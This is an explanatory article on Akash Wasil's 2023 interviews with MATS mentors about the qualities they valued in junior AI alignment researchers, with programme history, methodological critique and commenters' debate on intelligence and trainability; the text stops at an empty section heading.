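# "Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers": Akash Wasil's 2023 interviews with MATS mentors

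## The programme, the seven interviews and what they can show

Akash Wasil's *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* is a short post published on 14 February 2023 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where people in AI safety do much of their informal writing. Wasil interviewed seven mentors of newcomers to AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend). According to the post, the mentors valued perseverance, resourcefulness, a well-developed view of how AI could go wrong, machine learning skills, and clear communication, or found these qualities lacking in the people they supervised.

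All seven interviewees had mentored for the same training programme, SERI MATS. Much of what they could see depended on whom it admitted and how it ran.

### MATS in 2022

MATS pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. The name then stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. The programme was called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran it in 2022 and early 2023. The organisers used "theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles, as opposed to running experiments. The programme began as a trial with one mentor, the researcher Evan Hubinger.

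Summer 2022 was the first full-scale round. MATS counts 31 scholars (its term for participants at the time) and seven mentors from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a few other organisations. SERI partnered with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 to support the partnership.

The mentors had a good deal of say over whom they got. According to the call for applications, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the organisers asked each mentor for a set of questions sufficient to identify people they would be happy to supervise. Applicants had to answer a separate set in writing for each mentor they applied to. Because the organisers considered mentor time their scarcest resource, they deliberately set a high bar, preferring to reject a strong applicant rather than admit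 a weak one. Their ideal applicant knew the field about as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, had done technical research in some discipline, and was strongly motivated to make a career in alignment.

Under the plan, applicants who got past the questions first spent four weeks reading about one research agenda, for around ten hours a week. They then spent two weeks on a "research sprint" with a mentor to find out whether the two suited each other. If that went well, they moved on to eight weeks of research in Berkeley, from 25 July to 16 September. They received $6,000 for finishing the training and the sprint, and $16,000 at the end.

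Johannes Treutlein's summer pairing with Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, was productive. According to MATS's alumni profile *Johannes Treutlein*, he worked under Hubinger, and the two went on to write the paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* together. Treutlein then published a follow-up with other colleagues and started a PhD. He has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024.

A bigger round was nearly over when Wasil's post appeared. MATS reports 58 scholars and 17 mentors for winter 2022–23, with the Berkeley part due to end on 24 February. The call for that round, *SERI MATS Program* (2022), describes streams that were each built around one research agenda. In it, the organisers warned that some mentors' questions were hard and told scholars to expect about one to two hours a week with their mentor.

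### The interviews

Wasil did the interviews as a contractor for SERI MATS but published the results in a personal capacity, noting that the organisation did not necessarily share the views in them. Wasil had been a PhD student in clinical psychology and had already written posts for people new to alignment, including one on traps that new researchers fall into.

Akash Wasil had raised the subject of these interviews in an earlier post, where he listed four questions to ask nearly every AI safety researcher. The last was what qualities they look for in promising people "beyond general intelligence".

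Wasil's 2023 post gives three examples of the questions Wasil asked mentors. One was who their most promising scholars had been, what made them stand out and what had impressed the mentor. Another was which important qualities or skills most MATS scholars seemed to lack. The third was what the mentor's own scholars had lacked most, and what would have given their work more impact. Unlike the older question, none of these excludes intelligence.

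Two of the three questions are about what scholars lacked, and a mentor answering them would not mention a quality that every scholar had. If all the scholars could write decent code, no mentor would complain about code, however much the work depended on it. Wasil sorted the answers to all three questions under one set of headings, so a quality may be listed because it distinguished the best scholars, because most scholars lacked it, or both. The post reports that many scholars struggled with perseverance and resourcefulness and that the promising ones did not, but on communication it reports only the complaint.

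The mentors were talking mainly about the Summer and Autumn 2022 cohorts. Wasil does not explain what the autumn cohort was, but it may have been, or included, an extension in London. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) describes a grant of $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, to host scholars from a cohort that had started in Berkeley.

### Who the mentors were

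Wasil does not name the seven interviewees and describes them only as current or former mentors. SERI's summer call for applications listed six people: Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Some of the seven may have been among them. The winter call listed seventeen people, four of whom (Barnes, Hubinger, Wentworth and Armstrong) were also on the summer list, so the two calls list nineteen people in total.

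Wasil interviewed seven mentors and MATS counts seven for the summer, but these may not be the same people. Any of the summer mentors could have declined, the autumn may have brought in others, and the post doesn't link any interview to a named mentor.

One mentor has probably identified themselves in the comments on LessWrong. Wasil quotes someone who had read everything on "Paul's blog" (the writing of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) and found it very valuable. A commenter replied that they were "pretty sure" the quotation was theirs, and that they had meant only one of Christiano's three blogs. Another commenter, who had also seen something of the MATS cohorts, did not think they themselves were the mentor in question, which leaves open whether Wasil interviewed them too. Nobody else seems to have confirmed taking part.

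Anonymity probably helped the mentors to be frank, since in a programme with 31 scholars, readers could have narrowed a named mentor's criticism to four or five people. But it also makes the answers harder to interpret. Mentors on different agendas need different things from a scholar, and Wasil remarks that the call for machine learning skill came mainly from those who worked on large language models. Without knowing how many of the seven did such work, a reader cannot tell whether that skill is a minority preference or close to a requirement.

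### How much weight the answers can bear

The seven interviewees would make up more than a third of the nineteen mentors in the two calls for applications, so the post is a fairly reliable report of what this programme's mentors thought in 2022. It is a much weaker guide to the field, because seven is a small sample of alignment researchers. A quality's absence from the list is poor evidence that researchers in general do not care about it. If one in five alignment researchers would name some further quality as essential, the chance that seven drawn at random would include none of them is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 per cent. Wasil's seven were also not a random draw, since they had all chosen to mentor for one programme with a leaning towards theory.

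Wasil also doesn't say how many mentors brought up each quality, so "mentors noted" could mean all seven or three. Wasil numbers the qualities from one to five but never presents this as a ranking. With so few interviews, even exact counts would not support much of a ranking, because a difference between five mentions and three could easily arise by chance.

The post also has no measure of how the scholars did afterwards, and in February 2023 it was too early to check whether the relentless and resourceful ones would do better research than the rest. "Most promising" was a mentor's impression, formed over a few months. The summer programme had ended only five months before the post came out, and Treutlein's job at Anthropic was still more than a year off. MATS now lists Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, among its notable early alumni, but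 both were in the winter cohort, which was not the main subject of the interviews.

Hindsight makes this worse. The mentors already knew whose project had worked when they described what those people were like, and with a trait such as staying cheerful and energetic the cause may run the other way. A scholar whose second idea pays off in week three has every reason to be energetic in week six. One who has met two dead ends in an eight-week programme may look discouraged because of the dead ends. Mentors who saw their scholars for an hour or two a week would have had trouble telling these cases apart. (They would have had no trouble noticing a badly run meeting, which may be part of why communication made the list.)

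With 31 scholars and seven mentors in the summer, each mentor had between four and five scholars on average, so "my most promising scholar" often meant the best of a handful. All of them had already given satisfactory answers to selection questions written by their mentor. Traits that the questions selected for would vary less among those admitted, and so would seem to matter less than they do among applicants at large, an effect called range restriction.

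Some of what the mentors blamed on the scholars may have been the programme's fault. They complained that some scholars did not know what to do when stuck and rarely talked to others in their stream. The summer and autumn scholars had less help with these problems than the winter scholars did. Wasil notes at the end of the post that the winter round added a scholar support team, a community manager, regular networking events, workshops on research strategy and technical writing, and a group of alumni to assist newcomers. If scholars with that support got stuck less often, the earlier scholars' apparent lack of resourcefulness was partly a lack of support, but the interviews took place too early to show whether this happened.

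Wasil compiled the list while working for the programme, which calls for a little caution as well. Months before the interviews, the organisers had written in their summer call that many possible alignment researchers were held back by ordinary barriers, such as having no peers or no route to a mentor, rather than by a lack of innate talent. A list made up largely of habits and skills that people can work on fits that belief well. This is no reason to think that Wasil misreported anybody, but the concern would be easier to set aside if there were transcripts to read.

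Wasil, a former student of clinical psychology, was surprised at how often the mentors talked about social skills, mental health and motivation, and wondered in the post whether this came from "fishing" for such answers. Wasil replies that these subjects were often among the top three things a mentor listed, even when the question was very open. This is a fair reply about the wording of the questions, since none of the three examples in the post mentions feelings, health or other people. But an interviewer also chooses which remarks to follow up and, later, which heading to put them under. A mentor's complaint that a scholar dropped a project too soon could be classed as poor motivation, or as poor judgement about which projects deserve more time. Somebody else would have to sort the same answers to find out how often Wasil faced a choice like that and which way it went, but Wasil did not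 publish them.

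## The five qualities the mentors named

Wasil gave each quality only a few sentences. Several researchers who supervise newcomers have written about their methods at greater length, and their accounts provide some of the missing detail. Wasil may or may not have interviewed any of these researchers.

### Endurance, happiness and perseverance

The mentors told Wasil that many scholars lost heart when they could not quickly find a promising research direction, or when the one or two they had explored came to nothing. The most promising scholars stayed energetic, curious and relentless even before they had a clear direction. This takes a different sort of endurance from working through a long problem sheet, because the problems on the sheet are known to have answers, whereas a scholar looking for a research direction may search for weeks with no sign of getting closer.

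Wasil doesn't explain the word "happiness" in the heading. It probably refers to a scholar's mood while persevering, since someone could persevere for eight weeks and be miserable throughout. Ethan Perez, who studies language models and has supervised MATS scholars, recommends an attitude that would make it easier to stay cheerful. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he advises researchers to treat every experiment as a win if they learn from it, because those who root for each experiment to succeed will have a hard time with the many that fail.

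Perseverance differs from resourcefulness, though the two are easy to confuse because both show when the work goes badly. A scholar can be cheerful and determined and still spend two weeks on a fault that a colleague could have explained in ten minutes.

### Hustle and resourcefulness

Under this heading, Wasil asks what scholars do when they get stuck. Many didn't know what to do, but the promising ones read related work, emailed people, found a relevant Discord server, browsed Twitter, or contacted other scholars and safety researchers.

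Wasil divides the quality into two parts, the ability to ask for help and peer mentorship. Many scholars wasted a lot of time trying to work things out alone, while the most promising ones found another scholar, or a researcher elsewhere in Berkeley, who could help them. Many also rarely interacted with the rest of their stream or the programme, while some of the best built relationships there that benefited both sides. Peer mentorship continues even when nobody has a particular problem to solve, so someone who hears about a colleague's project every few days may notice a mistake that the colleague would never have thought to ask about.

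The mentors said that scholars who found help elsewhere also saved them time. For example, a scholar who gets stuck on a Tuesday and waits for the following Monday's meeting loses most of a week, and may then use half the meeting on a problem that any competent programmer could have fixed. If another scholar fixes it that afternoon, the mentor can use the hour for questions that need a mentor.

This is no reason to avoid the mentor. Perez wants collaborators to notice when they are going slowly and to ask for help "quickly and shamelessly". One collaborator, commenting on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, thought that Perez's scholars at MATS and Astra, another fellowship, had communicated with Perez too little and booked too few meetings to ask for support. A scholar therefore has to judge which questions to take to whom, and with some mentors the more common mistake seems to be asking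 too little.

### Strong and concrete models of AI safety

A model of AI safety, in this sense, is a person's own worked-out picture of how AI could go wrong and what research would help. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, describes making such a picture more concrete. Nanda's first version was roughly that very capable AI is frightening because intelligence is powerful and clever people are worried. The later version was that training might produce a neural network with a different goal from the one its designers were training it towards, and that this goal might give the network a reason to seek power. This version is far more useful to a researcher, who can look for signs of such a goal or try to produce one in an experiment. Nanda admits to still taking a good deal on trust, including that deep learning will lead to human-level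 AI.

The mentors thought that strong models were important and hard to acquire, but they disagreed about how to acquire them. Some said that scholars often lack them until they have talked to people with good models and spent a lot of time trying to solve problems. One said that there was no good substitute for working closely with a mentor who has strong models. Others emphasized thinking independently about the problem for a long time.

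The mentors who recommended talking also wanted scholars to put in hours on the problems, but the two sides differ over how much a newcomer needs other people. Wentworth, one of the mentors on both of the programme's lists, wrote in September 2022 that most newcomers begin with the same few bad ideas. He guessed that about 75 per cent of those who came from machine learning first proposed some version of training an AI to help align AI, and that most newcomers needed around five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. One commenter objected that these were entire research topics rather than bad ideas. If Wentworth is right, a good critic could save a newcomer years. But a scholar who merely adopts a mentor's model also adopts its mistakes, and will struggle to tell when the evidence counts against it.

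Nanda used both methods. He asked researchers to explain concretely why their work would reduce the risk from AI, then summarised their answers and asked what he had got wrong. Doing this with several people let him compare their views and decide where he disagreed. He also recommends spending an hour with a blank document, writing out the case for working on AI safety and every objection to it. But he warns against withdrawing to think in isolation, because people also form their views by doing research and seeing what happens. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that researchers can sensibly gather most of their material from conversation and test it with their own thinking.

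Reading is an easier way to learn other people's models, and the mentors thought that scholars undervalued it. One mentor praised Paul Christiano's alignment blog. A LessWrong commenter who had read all three of Christiano's blogs found them valuable but did not recommend doing the same. The commenter thought that the returns diminish strongly after the first one or two dozen posts, and that academic coursework or the main results in a scholar's own area would then be worth far more. The commenter, who had read one or two papers a day as a graduate student, was also surprised at how little MATS scholars read. Another reader replied that reading one or two papers a day in detail would leave time for little else.

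Perez ranks reading much lower, calling research papers "generally not very important" compared with running one's own experiments. He makes exceptions for the start of a project, highly relevant new papers, and areas with a lot of relevant existing work. Some of the disagreement arises because the reading serves different purposes. Perez was advising people on how to carry out experimental projects, and he often sets the direction himself when he works with junior collaborators. A scholar who has to find a direction alone has more use for Christiano's arguments about what could go wrong.

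A good model of AI safety helps a scholar see whether an experiment would matter if it worked, though it does not make them quick at experiments. It overlaps in this way with research taste, which is not on Wasil's list.

### Machine learning and language model expertise

Some mentors, mainly those who worked on large language models, valued machine learning skills, a lot of experience playing around with language models, and strong intuitions about prompt engineering, which means wording a request so that a model does what the user wants. Wasil reports no particular failure for this quality.

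Perez recommends a workflow that shows why "playing around" belongs on the list. To test an idea, a researcher first sends 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window, rewording the prompt as mistakes appear, and then adds examples of good answers to the prompt. The researcher trains a model on such examples only after that. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs, is generally a last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code. Someone with good instincts for prompting may learn in an afternoon what would otherwise take a week of training runs.

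Perez also gives rough weights to the qualities he looks for in a collaborator: 70 per cent for getting ideas to work quickly, 20 for driving the direction of the project, 5 for communicating ideas clearly, and 5 for everything else, such as being a good teammate. He limits these weights to his own kind of work, highly experimental research on language models. Even for that work, they slightly understate the importance of social skills, because he counts asking for help under speed and direction.

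More theoretical mentors could want some of this skill too. In late 2022 Wentworth gave his next group a week of exercises on experiments. They had to train a simple network to recognise handwritten digits, then analyse mathematically how its errors change as its internal settings change. A participant named Rohan describes, in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022), not getting very far and taking this as a warning that good alignment research might require such skills.

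### Research communication

The mentors used "communication" mainly to mean how scholars handled short meetings. They wanted scholars to explain concisely what they had done and what was holding them up, to start with the most important points, and to lead the meeting themselves. Some felt that scholars who couldn't do this had wasted part of their limited time together. This skill is separate from writing papers, and a scholar who writes good papers could still spend most of a meeting recounting the week in order.

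Perez describes a good meeting from the mentor's perspective. The scholar has more results than they can discuss, so the scholar presents the ones that bear on a decision, then proposes next steps in order of priority. Ideally, the mentor mostly just agrees. To do this, the scholar must already have thought about what the results mean, so a mentor may mistake unclear thinking about the project for poor communication.

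Communication also differs from resourcefulness, though both involve talking to people. A resourceful scholar might email five researchers, but few of them will answer if the question comes after three pages of text.

### A failed experiment in week three

An invented example may help distinguish the five qualities. Dana is in the third week of her eight-week stay in Berkeley. She has trained a small language model to detect false statements in a larger model's answers, and on Friday she finds that it does no better than chance.

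If Dana has the perseverance the mentors described, she comes back on Monday wanting to know why, whereas without it she may spend the week wondering whether she belongs in the programme. If she is resourceful, she asks around until she finds a scholar who has built something similar and suggests checking whether the statements in her training data are labelled correctly. With enough experience of language models, she might have started by giving the small model twenty easy statements in a plain prompt, a quicker way to see whether it could do the task at all.

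If she has a strong model of AI safety, she would also ask whether the detector is worth fixing. If she is worried about an AI that deceives people on purpose, a detector that catches honest factual mistakes might be of little use even if it worked, and she would do better to design another experiment. If she communicates well, she starts her next meeting by telling her mentor that the detector failed, that a third of the labels were wrong, and that she has to choose between relabelling the data and changing the question, so that they have most of the hour to discuss the choice.

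One quality can also interfere with another. Dana may be so determined to make the detector work that she spends weeks four and five working on it alone. This looks like the relentlessness the mentors admired, but it also wastes time in the way they complained about under resourcefulness. She could avoid this by setting a limit, say one day, after which she has to ask somebody for help.

Perseverance can also turn into a refusal to drop a bad idea. In *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* (2022), Wentworth imagines a young researcher with her first promising idea. When it runs into trouble, she looks for excuses to keep it, because without it she would have nothing. Wentworth did the same at school, when he believed he had found a fast way to factorise large numbers and told himself that the one step that didn't work was unimportant. He thinks that trying to suppress the attachment usually fails.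 He recommends finding more ideas instead, so that losing any one hurts less.

For Dana, that would mean spending part of week four listing other experiments before she decides about the detector. The mentors complained about scholars who became discouraged after one or two directions failed, so they presumably wanted scholars to keep searching, which a scholar can do after dropping an idea. Perez likewise thinks it fine to switch projects once the returns diminish. Neither he nor Wentworth offers a rule for when to switch, and switching would also take up a lot of Dana's remaining five weeks.

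A newcomer who asks many researchers for help may get conflicting advice about what to work on. Nanda offers a toy argument for following just one of them. If ten good researchers all believe different things and each is equally likely to be right, a newcomer should give each view a 10 per cent chance, but will get much more done by picking one researcher and working wholeheartedly within that person's agenda. Dana could take this as a reason to accept practical help from anyone who offers it but let fewer people decide what she works on.

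### How John Wentworth trained his scholars

Wentworth trained about a dozen people through MATS in summer 2022. *MATS Models* (2022) describes his methods, which relate to most of the qualities in Wasil's list but divide them among several people.

He put his scholars into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helped the others to express their ideas and wrote up the results. He reasoned that it is hard to find someone who is strong in even two of theory, experiment and writing, let alone all three. Members of such a team could make up for each other's gaps, so no one scholar needed every quality on Wasil's list. Each scholar also had two peers to talk to, so peer mentorship depended less on who was outgoing.

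Wentworth expects the listener to do more of the work of communication than the mentors in Wasil's interviews did. While a theorist tries to explain a half-formed intuition, the facilitator asks for concrete examples and repeats back what they have understood. Facilitators don't add ideas of their own, because these could easily replace the theorist's vague intuition by accident. Wentworth found that almost everyone was too polite and did not nag enough for examples. The mentors had little time to spare and wanted scholars to arrive with a clear idea and steer the conversation themselves. A scholar who has spent an hour with a good facilitator beforehand should find that easier.

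For experiments, Wentworth taught his scholars to look for a quick way of examining a system rather than test one hypothesis at a time. A yes-or-no test yields at most one bit of information. A good way of examining the system can answer the same question and also reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. Dana, for example, would study which statements the detector flags before running it again in the hope of a better score. Wentworth admits that the exercise relied heavily on his own feedback to each group, which slightly supports the view of the mentor who saw no substitute for working closely with a mentor.

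The exercise closest to the mentors' third quality was the "game tree" of alignment. In one giant document, about 15 people listed strategies for making AI safe, ways each strategy could fail, patches for those failures, and ways the patches could fail. They were then supposed to look for recurring obstacles, on the theory that these are the problems most worth working on. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that the document was unmanageable.

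Wentworth also spent two days teaching scholars to predict what he would say about an idea, and a third day teaching them to predict what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, would say. One commenter worried that such exercises push people into thinking in a crude version of somebody else's terms. Wentworth replied that participants seemed to keep their own thinking separate from their model of him. When he disagreed with one of them, the participant would sometimes answer that their mental copy of him had already raised the objection.

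Wentworth tentatively thought the summer had cut about three years from the time a typical participant would need to start producing useful ideas. He had no comparison group, and he judged the ideas himself. People who have practised predicting his objections will bring him proposals he objects to less, whether or not the proposals are better.

The training lasted three weeks, and Wentworth thought he would need more like a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. The scholars lacked technical knowledge and practice on problems that everyone else had failed to solve. Wentworth had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. He insisted that the aim must be to solve the problem outright, although the attempt would probably fail. Working this way would give scholars direct practice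 in the endurance that the mentors found lacking, but a month on one problem would take up half of their time in Berkeley.

The training for his next group lasted six weeks, with four sessions a week that usually took about an hour. He still concluded that many of the exercises had needed more time. In a comment on Rohan's account, he said he had also misjudged a workshop on turning intuitions into mathematical conjectures, because this group needed very different things from the people he had run it with before.

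## Whether the list leaves out intelligence, and whether its qualities can be learned

Newcomers who tell Akash Wasil what they think they lack often say they aren't smart enough, aren't geniuses or don't have a PhD. The mentors named other qualities. Wasil only calls this difference interesting, but hopes readers will find skills to work on and won't conclude that someone without a natural gift can never be a good researcher. A nervous applicant could easily take the difference as evidence that intelligence matters less than newcomers fear.

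That conclusion depends on four assumptions: that the newcomers and the mentors were talking about similar people, that the mentors said what they thought, that the qualities they named are different from intelligence, and that the qualities that distinguished the best scholars in the programme also matter among people hoping to join it.

The assumption about similar people is shaky because Wasil doesn't say how many of these newcomers had been MATS scholars. Someone MATS rejected might be right to think they lacked ability, and they could learn nothing about that from the mentors' answers. The worry about PhDs is easier to check. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 23 per cent of the scholars in that round had a PhD or were working towards one, so most got in without one. A PhD may still have improved an applicant's chances, but we would need the same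 figure for applicants to know.

### What the mentors may have left unsaid

A LessWrong commenter pointed out that mentors may be uncomfortable saying that their better scholars were the smarter ones, even if it is true. The commenter thought this was only part of the explanation.

Wasil evidently wrote the reply, since its writer describes listening to the mentors' answers. Mentors can call someone smart in more acceptable ways, such as by praising their reasoning, judgement or research taste. Wasil listened for such remarks and rarely heard them. The closest quality that mentors often mentioned was "strong and concrete models of AI safety", which Wasil admitted could loosely mean having smarter thoughts about alignment.

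This is a reasonable answer to the worry about politeness, but the mentors could also have had a practical reason for leaving out intelligence. A contractor for the programme had asked them what would have given their scholars' work more impact. The programme can act on the answer that scholars should have asked for help sooner, but it can't do much with the answer that they should have been cleverer, except perhaps at the next round of admissions.

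The wording of the 2023 questions allowed intelligence as an answer. But in an earlier post, Akash Wasil asked about qualities "beyond general intelligence", which suggests that Wasil already took the importance of intelligence for granted. If the mentors did too, they may not have thought it worth mentioning.

Another commenter questioned whether the list leaves intelligence out. The commenter thought that, apart from perseverance, the listed qualities (resourcefulness, models of AI safety, machine learning expertise and communication) are strongly correlated with being smart, so the mentors might just be dividing up the same ability differently, and perhaps more politely.

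Wasil's earlier post gives the objection some support. One of its four questions for researchers is how their work would help to produce aligned AI if their whole research programme succeeded. Wasil used the answers partly to judge people's reasoning abilities. But it is hard to answer well without a worked-out model of AI safety, so a good answer is evidence of both reasoning ability and such a model.

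A similar argument took place over *Against the smarts fetish*, an essay on the EA Forum about the traits people need to do a lot of good. One reader thought nearly all the traits it listed were reasons to value intelligence more, because the people who had them were among the smartest the reader knew. The exceptions were being driven and treating others with kindness and respect. The reader suggested adding mental stamina, such as being able to do ten hours of focused work a day, which seemed to have little to do with being smart. *Against the smarts fetish* accepts that many of its traits probably correlate with IQ, but argues that they are probably easier to improve than IQ.

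That is a good answer if the correlation is well short of perfect. A correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and communication, for example, would leave three quarters of the variation in communication unexplained by intelligence. MATS's retrospective on a later round, Winter 2023–24, quotes a mentor who thought "one or two" of their scholars were hidden talents who would be great researchers if something like poor communication weren't blocking them.

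### Sam Bowman's comment

The strongest support for Wasil's side came from Sam Bowman, a professor who had been recruiting people for alignment research on language models at New York University. Bowman called newcomers' preoccupation with genius the most frustrating thing about efforts to bring people into alignment. He thought some important formal or theoretical areas very likely do need to recruit mostly for something like genius, but that much more of the work being done, and far more of the hard-to-fill jobs, depend much more on the five qualities.

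Bowman had supervised or trained machine learning researchers for about eight years, and would "pretty much always" hire a candidate at the 90th percentile on two or three of the five skills over one who is no better than the 70th percentile on those skills but has some classic sign of raw intelligence. Such signs include a world-class result in the international olympiad in mathematics or informatics, or a verified IQ of 160.

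Bowman would give up a very large advantage in measured intelligence for a moderate one in these skills. On a normal curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the average and the 70th about 0.5, so the preferred candidate leads by roughly 0.8 standard deviations on each of two or three skills. If people interested in alignment have an average IQ of 120, the other candidate is 40 points above that average, or more than two and a half standard deviations on the usual scale.

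Bowman's view is still an experienced supervisor's preference, not a study of how the two kinds of researcher turned out. Bowman also worked on language models, where researchers run many experiments, while MATS in 2022 leaned towards theory. Some of Wasil's mentors may therefore have worked in the areas where Bowman expected genius to matter most.

Bowman also limited the comment to people who tend to be interested in machine learning alignment research, and assumed that all of them could, if they tried, get above-average grades in a science or engineering degree at a top 100 university. Bowman wasn't saying that intelligence matters little among people in general, so a newcomer who doubts they could get such grades can't take much comfort from the comparison.

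### Why selection can hide the importance of ability

The same condition applies to the mentors' answers, since MATS had already selected everyone they described. This range restriction could make ability look unimportant to them even if it mattered a great deal.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher's success is the sum of two independent traits, ability and persistence, each with a standard deviation of 1 among applicants. The variance of success is then 1 + 1 = 2, and each trait's correlation with success is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

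Now suppose a programme selects for ability, which halves the standard deviation of ability among those it admits but leaves that of persistence unchanged. The variance of success falls to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The correlation between ability and success falls to 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, while the correlation between persistence and success rises to about 0.89.

A mentor who met only the admitted scholars would find persistence roughly twice as good a predictor of success as ability. Yet an extra unit of ability would still add exactly as much to a scholar's success as an extra unit of persistence. These figures are illustrative, not data from MATS.

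MATS does seem to have selected for ability, though. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), MATS told critics that its mentors generally choose highly technically capable people who are already involved in AI. For Winter 2023–24, MATS hired a testing company to measure general programming skill. Forty per cent of accepted scholars had perfect scores, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. Mentors still rejected some applicants with perfect scores. One mentor rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect score, then said in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

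Programming is only one kind of ability, and this round was a year after the ones Wasil's mentors discussed. The selection may also have reduced differences in persistence. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that their difficult application process discourages some promising candidates, and those who give up halfway through a long set of questions may well be less persistent. If selection reduced the differences in both traits about equally, the mentors would have had a fairer view of the traits' relative importance than the example suggests.

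None of this makes the mentors' advice worse for scholars already in the programme. They have all passed the same selection, so they may well gain most by working on persistence or communication. Applicants, who haven't yet been selected, can't assume the same.

### Can people learn these qualities?

Wasil thought that all of the qualities are at least somewhat malleable and that many are highly malleable. Wasil also noted that many great researchers are weak in one or two of these areas, and suggested that general training could help with things like what to do when stuck, when and how to ask for help, how to lead a meeting with a mentor, and how to stay motivated when lost.

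The commenter who had read one or two papers a day as a graduate student agreed, citing their own experience. About a year earlier, they had probably been two standard deviations less relentless and motivated in their research, and one standard deviation less resourceful. A change of two standard deviations is enough to take someone from the 16th percentile to the 84th, but this is one person's estimate of their own past self. The commenter didn't say what caused the change, and a more interesting project or better colleagues could make someone more relentless without any training. They added that a year earlier they would have named low motivation as their main problem, not a lack of intelligence, so not every newcomer has the worries Wasil described.

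Another commenter doubted that traditional teaching could do much for any of these skills, and expected people to work most of them out for themselves. This is compatible with Wasil's claim, since people can learn a skill on their own even if a class can't teach it. But if the commenter is right, a workshop on perseverance would do little good.

Much of the discussion was about whether a PhD teaches these qualities. One commenter thought it would, and that even if a PhD was not the most efficient way to learn them, it at least offered a blueprint to follow. On the EA Forum, Dunning K., who was not doing an AI PhD, had the impression that these skills are among the main things people learn in one, or at least have to deal with.

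A former PhD student, by contrast, learned these skills only in the few months after leaving, though much of what they learned drew on their time in the PhD. They thought the strain a PhD puts on mental health makes it a bad environment for most people to learn in.

Bowman took a position in between, saying that PhD programmes nudge students towards these skills in many ways and that people with PhDs are much stronger than average at most of them. But Bowman didn't think it obvious that a PhD is close to the ideal way to learn these skills, or that everyone who earns one has learned them. Bowman thought that programmes often teach students to stay motivated and look after their mental health by throwing them into stressful and confusing situations without much help, then giving the degree to those who find a way through.

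If that is how it works, selection explains some of the difference between PhD-holders and everyone else, because students who never found a way through didn't get PhDs. Still, the exchange makes newcomers' worry about lacking a PhD look less misguided. Someone who hasn't done one has probably had less practice at being stuck for months, which is close to what the mentors were complaining about.

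### Scholar Support

MATS was already trying to provide some of this help when Wasil's post appeared. For the winter round, it had added Scholar Support staff, who met scholars one to one to help with research strategy and whatever was holding them up.

Scholars who were criticized for not asking for help may have been reluctant to reveal problems to the people evaluating them. The staff were separate from the mentors to avoid this problem. *Air-gapping evaluation and support*, a short essay that MATS's later retrospectives cite, argues that people hide their problems from anyone who will judge them, so those who help should not pass on what they hear to those who evaluate. At MATS, the mentors helped decide who could stay for an extension, so even a resourceful scholar who had been stuck for two weeks had a good reason not to tell their mentor.

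Rocket and colleagues tried to measure what this support achieved in Summer 2023, when MATS had five coaches. Of the 60 scholars, 49 met a coach at least once, though ten of them accounted for half of the coaching hours. MATS asked those who had used the service how many extra productive hours it had given them over the previous eight weeks. The mean answer was 22 hours. The median was 8 hours, about 2.5 per cent of eight 40-hour weeks.

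MATS also asked scholars how large a grant they would have wanted in place of the coaching. The mean answer was $3,705, but the median was only $750, and one scholar answered $40,000. The coaching seems to have helped the typical scholar a little and a few scholars a lot. The 28 who gave written feedback most often said the coaches had helped with career planning and prioritising tasks, and only 7 per cent of them mentioned communication with mentors and peers.

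These are scholars' own estimates, and MATS had no comparison group without coaching. Scholars also gave the whole programme about 7 out of 10 for improving their ability to revise a research direction independently. This rating covers the mentors, the other scholars and eight weeks of practice, as well as the coaches.

The research plans that scholars wrote halfway through the summer give a rough idea of which quality remained difficult. Scholars had to explain which danger from AI they were addressing, how their project would help, and what they would do. They tended to lose the most marks on the first two parts, which were closest to what the mentors called a model of AI safety. However, some scholars neglected the exercise because they didn't need the marks, and some mentors told scholars to get on with their research instead.

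For Winter 2023–24, MATS mostly replaced Scholar Support with what it called research management, which it had tried with Ethan Perez's scholars the previous autumn. Each week, a staff member asked every scholar how the project was going and what the main bottlenecks were, then sent Perez a report. Perez said these reports provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. The change made support less separate from evaluation, because the organisers had come to think that strict confidentiality kept too much useful information from mentors.

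The median scholar reported getting 10 per cent more done because of research management, and the median mentor reported the same for their own work. But a scholar may get more done because someone asks about their bottlenecks each week, without getting better at noticing them alone. To find out whether scholars had learned this skill, MATS would have to follow them after the weekly meetings stopped and, ideally, compare them with similar scholars who never had the meetings.

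MATS has also relied on choosing people who already have the skills it wants. After Summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues concluded that some scholars were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified these scholars. A MATS stream in security engineering lists the ability to "quickly unblock yourself" as essential for applicants.

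## Research taste, later interviews and the post as advice for applicants

Research taste is the judgement to pick promising questions, informative experiments and the right next step. It is not among the five qualities in Wasil's post, though people sometimes credit the post with recommending it, and Wasil rarely heard the mentors praise it. Within a year, some researchers were telling newcomers that taste was the most important thing to develop, and employers in AI safety have since come to value it highly too. Anyone using the post as advice needs to know why seven mentors said so little about it.

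### How taste works

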